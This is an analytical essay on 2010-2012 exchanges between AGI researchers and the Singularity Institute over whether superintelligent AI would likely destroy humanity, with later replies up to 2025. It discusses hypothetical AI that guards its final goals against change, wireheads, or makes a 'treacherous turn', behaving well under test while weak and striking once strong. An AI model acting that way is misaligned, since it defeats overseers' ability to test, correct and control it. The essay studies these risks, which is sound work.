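# Objections from AGI researchers to the Singularity Institute's case for AI risk, 2010 to 2012, and the replies

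## The Singularity Institute, the AGI researchers and the question between them

The Singularity Institute was a research non-profit whose staff argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans would be disastrous for humanity unless its designers had first worked out how to give it goals that were good for people. Between 2010 and 2012, Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang, Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore each published objections to that argument. All four worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to handle about as wide a range of problems as a human can, and took the technology seriously. They disputed different parts of the inference from great intelligence to disaster, for reasons that sometimes conflict.

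### The Institute and its writers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, was the Institute's main theorist. He gave the name Friendly AI to what the Institute wanted, an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. In 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published a debate between him and the economist Robin Hanson as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the book's front matter, the Institute described him as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI. Much of his case was spread over posts on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, and the Institute's critics found it hard to work out exactly what he was arguing.

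Michael Anissimov, a long-serving staff member, and Anna Salamon, who wrote and lectured on the subject, also put the Institute's case to outsiders. Luke Muehlhauser wrote most of the formal replies. He recalled in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) that the Institute hired him in September 2011, and by the time of that exchange he was its Executive Director. He had already co-written two papers on what he called the basics, one with Salamon and one with Louie Helm. The Institute's researchers were not trying to build an AGI. The Institute ran public conferences called the Singularity Summits, and Goertzel credited it with inviting speakers who disagreed with it.

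### The four critics

In 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly gave seed funding to OpenCog, an open-source project through which he was trying to build an AGI, and he took the title of Director of Research at the Institute. In an October 2010 post carried by the technology-ethics think tank IEET, he wrote that he had never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The connection weakened when Michael Vassar took over the Institute's leadership from Tyler Emerson. After the Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, Goertzel gave up the title but remained an adviser. OpenCog combined several methods, including a probabilistic reasoning engine and a component that learned small programs. Early in 2012 he estimated that about half of the design had been implemented. He expected the finished system to resemble a gifted but ignorant child that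 people would have to teach about the world, and much of his confidence about safety rested on that teaching.

Pei Wang, of Temple University, edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and was developing a reasoning system called NARS. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, a real mind must always act with too little information, time and computing power. Muehlhauser considered AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computation, a landmark. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang said that AIXI was not intelligent at all by his definition, and that most of the Institute's conclusions applied to systems of that type and hardly to his own.

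Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was proving results about idealised agents. He had been arguing with the Institute since at least 2003, longer than the dialogues might suggest. His web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists a 2003 critique of its guidelines on Friendly AI, a 2005 critique of its theory of "collective volition" and a 2006 reply to Yudkowsky. *Model-based Utility Functions*, which Wang's journal published in May 2012, dealt with "wireheading", in which an agent deceives itself into registering success. It proposed defining the agent's goal over its learned model of the world, so that the agent would give a low value to the results of deluding itself. Later that year the Institute gave another of his papers its prize for the best AGI safety paper at AGI-12, part of a conference series that Goertzel had founded, and in December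 Hibbard became a research associate of the Institute. It is a little odd to class him as an opponent, since he took the technical problem seriously and disagreed with the Institute in thinking it too pessimistic about that problem.

Loosemore, who gave Wells College in New York State as his affiliation in a later paper, wrote about the motivation of AGI systems. In the discussion of his essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he complained that readers misunderstood how his systems would correct themselves because they overlooked the design he had in mind, which he called "swarm relaxation". In such a system, behaviour results from many weak constraints balancing one another, and no single line of goal code determines it.

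### The order of events

Goertzel's post came first, in October 2010. It rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end humanity. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers questions about AI risk. An early instalment, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), appeared on 15 June. *Interview Series on Risks from AI*, an index of the series, lists both Wang and Loosemore among the respondents. The series ended in 2013 according to Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), but AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* dates it from 2011 to "probably" 2012 and counts 37 experts in all.

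Muehlhauser then conducted three written dialogues and published them on LessWrong. He and Goertzel exchanged messages from January to March 2012, and a second part followed in May. He corresponded with Wang for two weeks in April and with Hibbard from April to July. Loosemore made his objection separately in a 2012 essay, *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, and developed it in a conference paper two years later.

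### What they agreed on

Muehlhauser opened each dialogue with a list of six statements and adjusted the wording as he went. By the time he reached Hibbard, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), they came to this:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
2. Humans can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course in general. Powerful technologies can destroy it, people often act against their own interests, and they are unlikely to stop technological progress by choice.
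4. AGI will probably arrive this century.
5. AGI will greatly transform the world. It poses existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its whole future, along with other serious ones, but handled well it could be the best thing ever to happen to us.
6. Getting good results from AGI will take careful effort.

Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard all accepted the list, with small reservations. Wang's agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. Hibbard noted that several of the statements were predictions and so uncertain. In the earlier versions, the fifth statement called AGI "a potential existential risk". Hibbard asked to change this to "existential and other serious risks", because he worried more about AI that served a rich and powerful few than about AI that killed everyone. Goertzel had conceded the main point in 2010, when he wrote that in the worst case AGI could wipe out humanity.

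None of the three denied that AGI could be fatal. They differed little with Muehlhauser about what was possible, but they disagreed with him about whether to keep building AGI. The six statements they all accepted include no estimate of how likely a fatal outcome is and no recommendation about what to do. Muehlhauser suggested to both Wang and Hibbard that someone who accepted the statements and valued humanity might be expected to want safety research to speed up and AI capabilities research to slow down. Wang called this recommendation wrong because he thought nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow their work. Hibbard favoured more safety research but thought it impossible to slow capabilities research, given how many businesses, armies and governments wanted the results. Goertzel thought that holding back from AGI because of such speculative fears would itself be a serious mistake.

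### Goals, and the numbers attached to them

Nearly all the remaining argument was about goals. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. A machine whose final goal is to cure malaria might have the instrumental goal of raising money, and would drop that goal if money stopped being useful.

The Institute's writers usually described an AI's final goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent scores each action *a* open to it by its expected utility,

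EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

and takes the action with the highest score. The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the number that the function assigns to it.

Suppose designers want a machine to make people happy, and they write a utility function U that measures only how much pleasure people feel, from 0 to 10. Better medicine and shorter working hours would bring everyone to 7 for certain. A permanent drug drip would bring everyone to 10 with probability 0.9, or fail and leave them at 0 with probability 0.1. The expected utilities are 7 and 9, so the machine sets up the drip. The machine calculates correctly, but the designers left everything else they cared about out of U.

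A Friendly AI would not have this defect. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in a passage that Hibbard quoted back to Muehlhauser, described it as an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function". The function has to be a good one, and the AI has to keep it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discussed the proposal to program an AI to want what humans want before it improves itself beyond human control. They argued that what humans want is complex and very hard to specify.

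The word "before" matters there because of what the Institute called a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence through self-improvement. A hard takeoff may leave people no chance to notice and correct a badly chosen goal, while a gradual rise gives them some chance. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

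### Three questions about one machine

The happiness machine was a common example in these years. In 2012 Gary Marcus suggested in the *New Yorker* that a computer built to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip, and Loosemore later discussed this version in a piece for IEET. Muehlhauser described much the same outcome to Hibbard, with people lying on the ground attached to IVs after AIs had adjusted the reward systems in their brains. The example combines three questions, which the people arguing over it often failed to separate.

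One question is whether the machine will know what its designers meant. A system that has read what people write about their lives could presumably work out that nobody who asks for happiness has a drip in mind. A second question is whether that knowledge will motivate it. In the calculation above, U contains no term for what the designers meant, so the machine could predict their horror perfectly and the scores would still be 7 and 9. A third question is whether the machine will keep its original goal after years of learning from experience and perhaps of rewriting its own code.

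The drip requires a machine that keeps the goal its designers gave it and is not motivated by what they meant, but it does not require the machine to misunderstand them. In April 2012, Muehlhauser told Hibbard he agreed that a superintelligent machine able to destroy humanity would be able to learn human values, but added that "capability does not imply motivation". He was less careful in June, when he listed "literalness" among the dangers and wrote that such a machine would recognise only precise specifications of rules and values. That sounds like a claim that the machine will fail to understand, so critics could be partly excused for thinking the Institute was predicting a very powerful but obtuse machine.

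Loosemore attacked that picture. He argued that a machine that takes "make people happy" to mean the dopamine drip, against everything else it knows about people, has a fault in its reasoning that would have shown up everywhere else and kept it from ever becoming powerful. He also denied that a machine's understanding could be separate from its motives in the way the scenario requires. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he called the whole class of scenarios logically incoherent and expected that such a system would most likely detect the inconsistency itself. His argument is strongest if the machine's goal already includes checking its actions against the meaning of the instruction. The goal in the calculation above does not include that check, so someone would have to add it.

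Hibbard agreed with the Institute that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. He disagreed about how hard it would be to build a machine motivated to act on what it had learned. He would not have given a machine the goal "maximise pleasure", because he believed that any summary of human values a person could write down would be inaccurate. He wanted the machine to learn human values and a utility function to be derived from them. Reasonable people put human extinction at or near the bottom of their preferences, so he expected an adequate function to do the same, even if it was imperfect in other ways. He admitted that he had no proof of a solution.

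Goertzel and Wang both doubted that the machine would keep its goal, but they drew different conclusions. Goertzel suspected that an intelligent system that interacted freely with the world, and could revise its goals in the light of experience, would drift away from pointless ones. Wang did not predict which way the goals would change. He held that the goals an adaptive system actively pursues change with its experience, so one design can end up with very different goals depending on its upbringing. On this view the drip is not inevitable, but a machine that began with a wise and generous idea of human happiness could also lose it, and Wang accepted that no design could guarantee safety. Muehlhauser agreed that instrumental goals would shift with experience, but held that an advanced AGI would have reason to protect its final goals from change.

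## Goertzel's "Scary Idea" and the demand for a written argument

Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on 29 October 2010, after strangers told him they hoped his project would fail. He had recently blogged about OpenCog, and people who sided with the Singularity Institute filled the comments with warnings that an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would kill everyone. One of them compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust.

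Goertzel granted that the disaster in the Scary Idea was possible, but disputed that it was likely. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument that it was likely, and he asked readers to send him a link if one existed. Meanwhile, he put together such an argument himself from what he had heard and read.

### The argument as Goertzel rebuilt it

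It had four premises, which he gave in his own words and attributed to nobody in particular:

1. A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. It might ignore them entirely and use their molecules for something else.
2. Human value is complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values may not be good enough, and is likely to diverge quickly into something with little or no respect for them.
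3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

On these premises, if someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably go through a hard takeoff and become a superhuman mind. Most possible minds do not fit human values closely enough to keep people around, so this one probably would not either. Goertzel said the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises.

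The claim about how a takeoff ends is already very close to the conclusion. Someone who believes it needs only the likelihood of a takeoff to get the rest of the way, and the claims about random minds and fragile values are there as reasons for believing it. The argument also has two "probablys" in a row. Write T for a hard takeoff and D for disaster:

P(D) = P(T) × P(D | T) + P(not T) × P(D | not T).

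The four premises are relevant only to the first product. If the probability of a takeoff is 0.7, and the probability that a takeoff ends badly is also 0.7, that product is 0.49, or about even odds. For it to reach 0.9, each probability would have to be about 0.95. These figures are only illustrative, since neither side offered any, but they show why it mattered to Goertzel whether people said "probably" or "almost surely".

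Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but thought a mind with enough real-world intelligence might feel a connection to the universe that would keep it from crushing others. He was no surer of this than of its opposite. He agreed much less with the other three claims. He doubted that human value was fragile, because it had changed throughout history, already took many forms and would go on changing alongside technology. He could not put odds on a hard takeoff, and he had no strong sense of how one would end if it began from an AGI that seemed friendly but was not provably so. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the system that he expected people to identify only by experimenting with early AGIs.

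Goertzel mostly professed ignorance about takeoff and its outcome, and he complained that the Institute's supporters were claiming to know more than anyone did. That complaint seems fair, since showing that something frightening is possible does not show that it is likely. On fragile values, however, he made a claim of his own, and his evidence for it was thin. All the value systems in human history belonged to people with human brains, who feel pain and usually love their children. That values can change a good deal among such people is weak evidence about a machine that has only what its builders manage to put into it.

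A commenter on LessWrong thought Goertzel had also misidentified the difficulty. According to the commenter, the Institute worried less that roughly human values would diverge quickly than that getting them into a machine at all is harder than most AGI builders suppose. Goertzel came close to agreeing elsewhere in his post, where he called human value nebulous and ever-shifting and wrote that people grasp it mainly through practice and empathy.

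### Nobody builds a random mind

Of the four claims, Goertzel liked the one about random minds best and also resented hearing it most. He explained why most fully in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, where he described a guest lecture that Salamon gave in 2010 to a class he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. He was paraphrasing the lecture from memory, though he said a recording was online.

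As Goertzel remembered it, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers had based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from "mind space" has effectively no chance of being friendly to humans. He replied that this was irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others were proposing to build one with a roughly human-like architecture and a goal system that looked Friendly, bring it up with care, and make it part of society.

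Goertzel was right that even if friendly minds are rare among possible minds, it doesn't follow that an AGI people build will probably be unfriendly. How rare they are depends on how minds are sampled, and a figure based on, say, picking computer programs at random holds only for that method. AGI builders will choose programs quite differently. Similarly, nearly every hundred-letter string in a newspaper is English, though almost none would be if the letters were picked at random.

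The size of mind-space does show that a friendly AGI would owe its friendliness to how people made it, not to luck. How worrying this is depends on how far the builders can miss human values and still get a friendly machine. If small errors do little harm, Goertzel's well-brought-up, roughly human-like machine would probably be good enough. If human values are like the combination to a safe, which stays shut even when seven of the eight digits are right, his builders could come very close and gain nothing. So the premise about random minds supports the conclusion only together with the premise that human values are fragile, and in Goertzel's account Salamon offered only the first.

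His reply does not show that his own machine would be safe, either. A goal system that looks Friendly may not be. He also wanted the machine, unlike humans, to choose its actions rationally on the basis of its goals. People often avoid the consequences of their worst principles by failing to act on them consistently, and this machine would lack that protection.

LessWrong commenters made two further points against Goertzel in 2010. The first was that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind, since even people who raise tigers with great devotion sometimes lose an arm. The second was a reason to expect failure without assuming a random mind. Software nearly always has bugs in the parts its makers have not tested, and nobody can test beforehand how a self-improving AGI will treat people once it is far more powerful than they are. This is a better argument that failure is likely than the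 one Goertzel kept hearing. It is still incomplete, because most bugs make a program worse at its job, and this one would have to make the machine treat people badly while leaving its competence intact.

In Goertzel's paraphrase, Salamon instead fell back on saying that he must admit a non-zero risk, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he had had much the same argument with Anissimov and another supporter, Tom McCabe, and years earlier with Yudkowsky, Vassar and Emerson. He thought it intellectually dishonest to announce near-certain doom and then retreat to a platitude when challenged.

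It was certainly a retreat to something he had already granted. But a small risk of extinction can still be a reason to wait. Suppose that building AGI now carries a risk *p* of extinction, that waiting for a better theory would lower this to *r*, and that humanity runs a risk *q* of destroying itself some other way in the meantime. If only survival counts, waiting is better roughly when *p* is greater than *r* + *q*. If *p* is 5 per cent, *r* is 1 per cent and *q* is 2 per cent, people should wait, even though an AGI built now would probably not kill anyone. If *q* is 6 per cent instead, they should go ahead.

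The Institute could therefore have defended much of its advice without the Scary Idea. It would have needed estimates of all three quantities, and "non-zero" is too vague an estimate even for *p*. Goertzel's reasons for going ahead were largely about *q*. In the post, he suspected that unaided human minds might not cope with the other technologies they were developing, and that advanced AGI was the best hope of surviving the century. He also counted the people who die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, a harm of waiting that the comparison of extinction risks leaves out. He did not attach numbers to any of this.

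### Proof or experiment

The Institute took being careful to mean having a design whose safety was provable in advance. Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so he guessed that a provably safe AGI was one whose safety follows from mathematics and assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He wondered whether that party was the great majority of scientists or the Institute itself.

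Goertzel gave several reasons, of widely varying quality, to doubt that a proof of an AGI's safety was feasible. He argued that a proof about computation concerns an abstract machine, whereas a real computer obeys physics, and physicists revise their theories, so the proof might lose its relevance at the next revision. He also suggested that aliens might be waiting to eat us once humanity reaches an IQ of 333. He acknowledged that this sounded outlandish, but asked whether it was more so than the Scary Idea. Considerations like these would rule out a guarantee about anything, yet engineers still find it worth calculating whether a bridge will stand.

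Goertzel's doubt about the goal is much more serious. A proof that a certain kind of system will always pursue a goal G is useful only if G captures what people mean by safety, and nobody knew how to express that everyday notion as a formula. Yudkowsky had proposed "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which would derive an AI's goals from what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel admired it as science fiction but thought it incredibly infeasible. He had an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, but admitted that it was neither neatly formalised nor guaranteed to work.

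He also doubted that anyone could prove that a practical system would stay near its original goal, whatever that goal was. The best candidate he knew was his own GOLEM, a design for a self-modifying AI that might plausibly keep its initial goals as it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computation for anyone to build it soon. He suspected, from neuroscience and his work on AGI design, that a highly intelligent system with realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He still believed that GOLEM was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.

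Goertzel's doubts count against the Institute's proposed solution, but even if all of them were correct, the Scary Idea could still be true. Someone who believed that an AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly kill everyone, and who then learned that no such proof was possible, ought to conclude that nobody should ever build an AGI. Goertzel needed a separate reason to think that building one was reasonable.

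Goertzel proposed relying on the ordinary practice of science. People would build some early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers, video-game characters and helpers for scientists. They would study the ethics of these systems as closely as their cognition, and work towards a theory of both. Humanity would decide what to do next only after this work. It might build a superhuman AI, pause because of the risk, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technology in check. Goertzel expected people to know much more when they made that choice than anyone knew in 2010.

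This plan depends on the early systems staying weak enough to study. Goertzel recognized that believers in the Scary Idea would object that one of the artificial toddlers might take off and destroy everyone before the research was finished. He answered that he expected gradual progress up to the level of a very bright human. His practical disagreement with the Institute therefore depended more on takeoff speed, for which he had declined to give odds, than on any claim about mind-space.

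Goertzel named two dangers in his own plan. Malicious people might use early AGIs to do harm, or might rush to build a superhuman AGI that then did harm on its own. He described these dangers as different from the Scary Idea and not so different from the risks of other advanced technologies. A LessWrong commenter asked whether they really were different from the Scary Idea, and it is hard to see how the second danger is. A published theory of AGI would help careless builders as well as careful ones.

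### The promised argument and the concession

LessWrong took up the post at once. The link post there, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), drew a long discussion, and another post, "What I would like the SIAI to publish", followed on 1 November. The comments from ordinary readers in the thread are better evidence of how the Institute's audience understood the argument than of the Institute's own position. One reader was shocked that someone as clever and well-read as Goertzel could say that nobody had laid the idea out properly. Another found it odd that he claimed to have had to construct the argument, since his version matched what LessWrong had been publishing all along.

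One commenter pointed out that if the argument had already been written up, it should have been easy to send Goertzel the link he had asked for, and that if no single well-organised statement existed, the Institute should treat writing one as an obvious priority. Someone else recommended a recent two-page conference paper on why AGI *can* be an existential risk, but Goertzel had never denied that it can.

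In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel recalled that Anissimov, a member of the Institute's staff, had promised after the post appeared to write up a systematic and rigorous argument that an AGI not based on a theory of Friendliness was almost certain to kill everyone. By March 2012 Goertzel had seen no such argument from Anissimov, Yudkowsky or anyone else connected with the Institute. People kept telling him that he would find the arguments implicit in Yudkowsky's posts if he studied them long enough. Some of the ruder supporters who commented on his blog claimed that the Institute had *proved* that a human-level OpenCog would kill everyone, though Goertzel noted that these commenters were not the Institute's principals.

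Yudkowsky had told Goertzel several times that a clear rational argument need not be mathematical, and Goertzel agreed. He wanted a paper on the Scary Idea that met the standard of *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, in which the philosopher David Chalmers had recently argued step by step for the plausibility of a rapid growth in machine intelligence. Goertzel suspected that anyone who tried to write such a paper would find huge holes in the argument. He even wondered whether the Institute's people already sensed the holes and had avoided writing it for that reason.

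Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint. He wished Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier, and he proposed discussing the introductory paper he had just written with Salamon. Goertzel found little in it to dispute. Its boldest claim was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel called this almost obvious and far milder than what the Institute's supporters said to him in person. He also corrected Muehlhauser's summary of his position, saying his main complaint was that some of the Institute's core positions seemed almost certainly wrong, and that the lack of a written argument mattered because it left him nothing to engage with.

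He then asked the Institute to do one of three things in public:

- repudiate the Scary Idea;
- present a rigorous argument that it was true;
- say that it was a common intuition in the Institute's community, and admit that no rigorous argument for it existed at that point.

Goertzel added that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but not merely because someone had an intuition that it would.

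Muehlhauser replied the same day, 11 March 2012. He said he sympathised if Goertzel was correctly remembering his conversations with Salamon and the others. He stated publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal case for it that satisfied him. He also planned to write clear arguments for the Scary Idea, or for whatever he ended up believing after trying to formalise them.

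This was nearly what Goertzel had asked for. Muehlhauser, the Institute's Executive Director, called the Scary Idea a view, whereas Goertzel had called it an intuition, and an argument may exist in people's heads or across a few hundred blog posts even if nobody has published a satisfactory version. But Muehlhauser conceded that outsiders had no adequate text to assess, and he left open the possibility that carefully trying to write one would change his mind. Goertzel thanked him for a genuinely rational response.

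Muehlhauser made a similar admission that year to another critic, Holden Karnofsky, Co-Executive Director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. After reading a draft of Karnofsky's criticisms, Muehlhauser wrote that they were either correct or mistaken in ways that the Institute had not addressed "in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky (2012) published this comment with his criticisms in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and counted it in the Institute's favour.

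So the commenters who told Goertzel in 2010 that the matter was settled had no published argument that the Institute's own director would have called satisfactory. The Scary Idea may still be true, since people can have good reasons for a true belief and explain them badly in writing.

### Goertzel after 2012

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came much closer to the treatment of the Scary Idea that Goertzel had wanted. In a review essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) credited Bostrom with a more rigorous version of the idea than anyone at the Institute had produced, but judged that the added rigor did not make the arguments stronger. In 2010 he had listed Bostrom among the knowledgeable people who did not accept the idea.

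Goertzel acknowledged that Bostrom never stated outright in his book that AGI from ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. He found the claim implied in the choice of topics and in phrases such as the chapter title "Is the default outcome doom?", though he thought the chapter's real answer was "maybe". That reading is hard to test. If Bostrom argued only that doom is a serious possibility, Goertzel agreed with him and objected only to the emphasis.

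More surprisingly, Goertzel now agreed with much of his opponents' argument. He thought superintelligence was very likely possible and that self-improving machines were a very likely way to reach it. He expected the gap between human-level AGI and a transformed world to be significantly shorter than the 16 years that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted. He even tended to agree that an AGI that started with human-friendly goals and could freely modify itself would probably stop pursuing them eventually. He only partly accepted that its new goals would have little in common with human values, and he mostly rejected the conclusion that this would quite likely wipe out humanity. He thought AGIs far beyond us might go somewhere we cannot detect and leave us alone. In his view, people could no more predict this than ants could predict what settlers on a new continent would do to their colonies.

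In the review, he repeated and extended his old reply about random minds, arguing that a mind humans engineer and teach is not random, and neither are its descendants. This fits awkwardly with his concessions, because a mind's human origins are reassuring only to the extent that their influence lasts, and he had just agreed that the original goals probably would not last. He answered that goals are a poor description of any real intelligence. He hoped to build systems that were cooperative by nature and absorbed human values by living with people, with programmed goals as a temporary support in the early stages. He did not show that a cooperative disposition would survive repeated self-modification any better than a goal would.

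In the review, Goertzel also returned to the proposal to build AIs and study them. Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel considered this only a possibility, and suggested experiments on AIs below human level to find out when it happens and whether a good relationship between a system and its makers prevents it. Those experiments could be informative, but a system like the one Bostrom described would behave well in every test while it was weak, so its makers could not tell from the results whether it was treacherous. Researchers would have to find the conditions that produce treachery in simpler systems and then hope that the same conditions apply to a much more capable one.

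Ten years later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. Goertzel's reply, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, was out by 1 October 2025, when Clark (2025), an acquaintance from their mailing-list days, recommended it in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*. Goertzel said that it reached largely the same conclusion as his 2010 post. He again accused his opponents of going from "we cannot rule it out" to "almost certainly". He added that picking a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult, and that real AGIs would be "mind children" from a very biased sample, starting out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people.

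Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also made Goertzel's complaint that there was no agreed text. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published that November, they wrote that critics were telling them their work would destroy the world, but that they had no standard argument to answer. They thought the new book came closer than anything else to a canonical case, but that it offered too little evidence.

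In 2010 Goertzel could not say whether empathy grows with intelligence, but he had since become much more confident and now argued that in practice certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. He saw a limited version of the same link in large language models, whose behaviour people can influence through training.

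The animal evidence is suggestive at best. Mammals feed and protect their young, which could explain much of their warmth whether or not intelligence contributes to it. The language models seem to support a different conclusion from his. If training can shape how a model behaves, that is some reason to hope that people can teach values to machines, as he said. But it also suggests that the values come from the training rather than the intelligence, so different training could produce different values.

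A reader commented beneath the post that Goertzel had misdescribed the book. Goertzel had accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but their claim was about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies". The reader took this to mean neural networks that developers grow through training rather than design piece by piece. Goertzel did not expect such systems to become AGI merely by getting bigger, and was building his own system, Hyperon, differently, so his argument and the book's were partly about different machines. The distinction also affects his reply about random minds, because a developer who grows a mind through training may have much less control over which mind results than a parent or an engineer would like.

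## Whether a very intelligent system would keep a pointless goal

On 13 January 2012, the first day of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel brought up a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. The Institute's writers usually used the example of a machine that makes paperclips. Goertzel's machine would kill everyone, since people are made of molecules, and it could do so without hating anyone or misunderstanding anything. Goertzel suspected that such a machine could not exist. He and Muehlhauser returned to the question several times until May.

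### What makes a goal stupid

Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Any complex goal counts under this definition, so a machine that covered the universe with Mickey Mouse would be extremely intelligent. Goertzel found the definition useful in his own engineering but thought it was incomplete, because the Mickey Mouse goal seemed to him plainly stupid, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". He wanted an account of intelligence in which some goals are stupider than others, but he admitted that he did not have one.

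Muehlhauser preferred to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to get what one wants in many kinds of situation. This definition kept goals separate from ability. He asked whose goals Goertzel was using when he called it stupid to turn molecules into cartoon mice. Doing so is stupid for anyone who wants what humans want, but intelligent for an agent whose utility function ranks that outcome highest. People would intuitively find the goal stupid in either case, so Muehlhauser did not think the intuition was evidence about the machine.

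Goertzel complained that Muehlhauser was just insisting on his own definition of intelligence. He bet that in a hundred years the smartest beings on Earth would have a better one, and that Muehlhauser's remarks about Mickey Mouse would then look like rubbish. The two were partly talking past each other, because Muehlhauser had only stipulated his definition and was happy to use another or drop the word. He suggested they could instead talk about a machine with a vastly superhuman capacity for achieving complex goals, and ask whether it would decide to change its utility function. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (April 2012), he proposed the term "optimization power" for an agent's ability to arrange the world according to its preferences, across a very broad range of possible preferences and environments.

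Muehlhauser had the stronger argument on this point, because if Goertzel defined intelligence so that nothing intelligent could have a stupid goal, the Mickey Mouse machine would no longer count as intelligent but would be just as dangerous. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed a similar worry in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) with an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except for any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, the abilities that would make a machine powerful.

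Goertzel also disliked the term "optimization power". He compared it to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but misses most of what people do. He expected the concept of optimization to explain equally little about a superhuman mind. He may be right, but that is not very reassuring, because humans decide where dogs live and whether they breed even though dogs understand almost nothing about human life.

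In March, Goertzel had tried to define a stupid goal more exactly, as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it were free to learn from the world and revise its goals. This is an improvement because it makes stupidity a prediction about which goals survive rather than a matter of taste, so the objection "stupid by whose goals?" does not apply. However, Goertzel could not then use a goal's stupidity to explain why a system would abandon it. If "stupid" means that intelligent systems tend to abandon the goal, the explanation is circular. He needed an independent reason to expect them to abandon it.

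Other critics have suggested moral reflection as the reason a very intelligent system would drop a pointless goal. Dung writes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that Müller and Cannon argue that even humans can reconsider their goals by asking whether they are reasonable and morally defensible, so one might expect a superintelligence to be able to do the same. But an agent that reconsiders its goals needs some standard to judge them by. If its only standard is how many Mickey Mouse images a goal will produce, it will keep the goal of producing them however long it reflects. Goertzel's own reason had to do with computation.

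### The cost of explicit goals

Goertzel argued that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation compared with many other things an intelligent system does. To choose by expected utility, a machine that can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps would have to compare 10²⁰ sequences of actions and consider the different ways each might turn out. No real machine could make all its decisions like this. People mostly rely on habits, perceptions and hunches, and Goertzel thought that any highly intelligent system in the real world might likewise have to depend partly on implicit processes, which it does not deliberate about and which interact in complicated ways with its surroundings. The goal its designers gave it would then be only one influence on its behaviour. He thought such a system might naturally drift away from some goals and towards others, and he had a strong intuition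 that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal.

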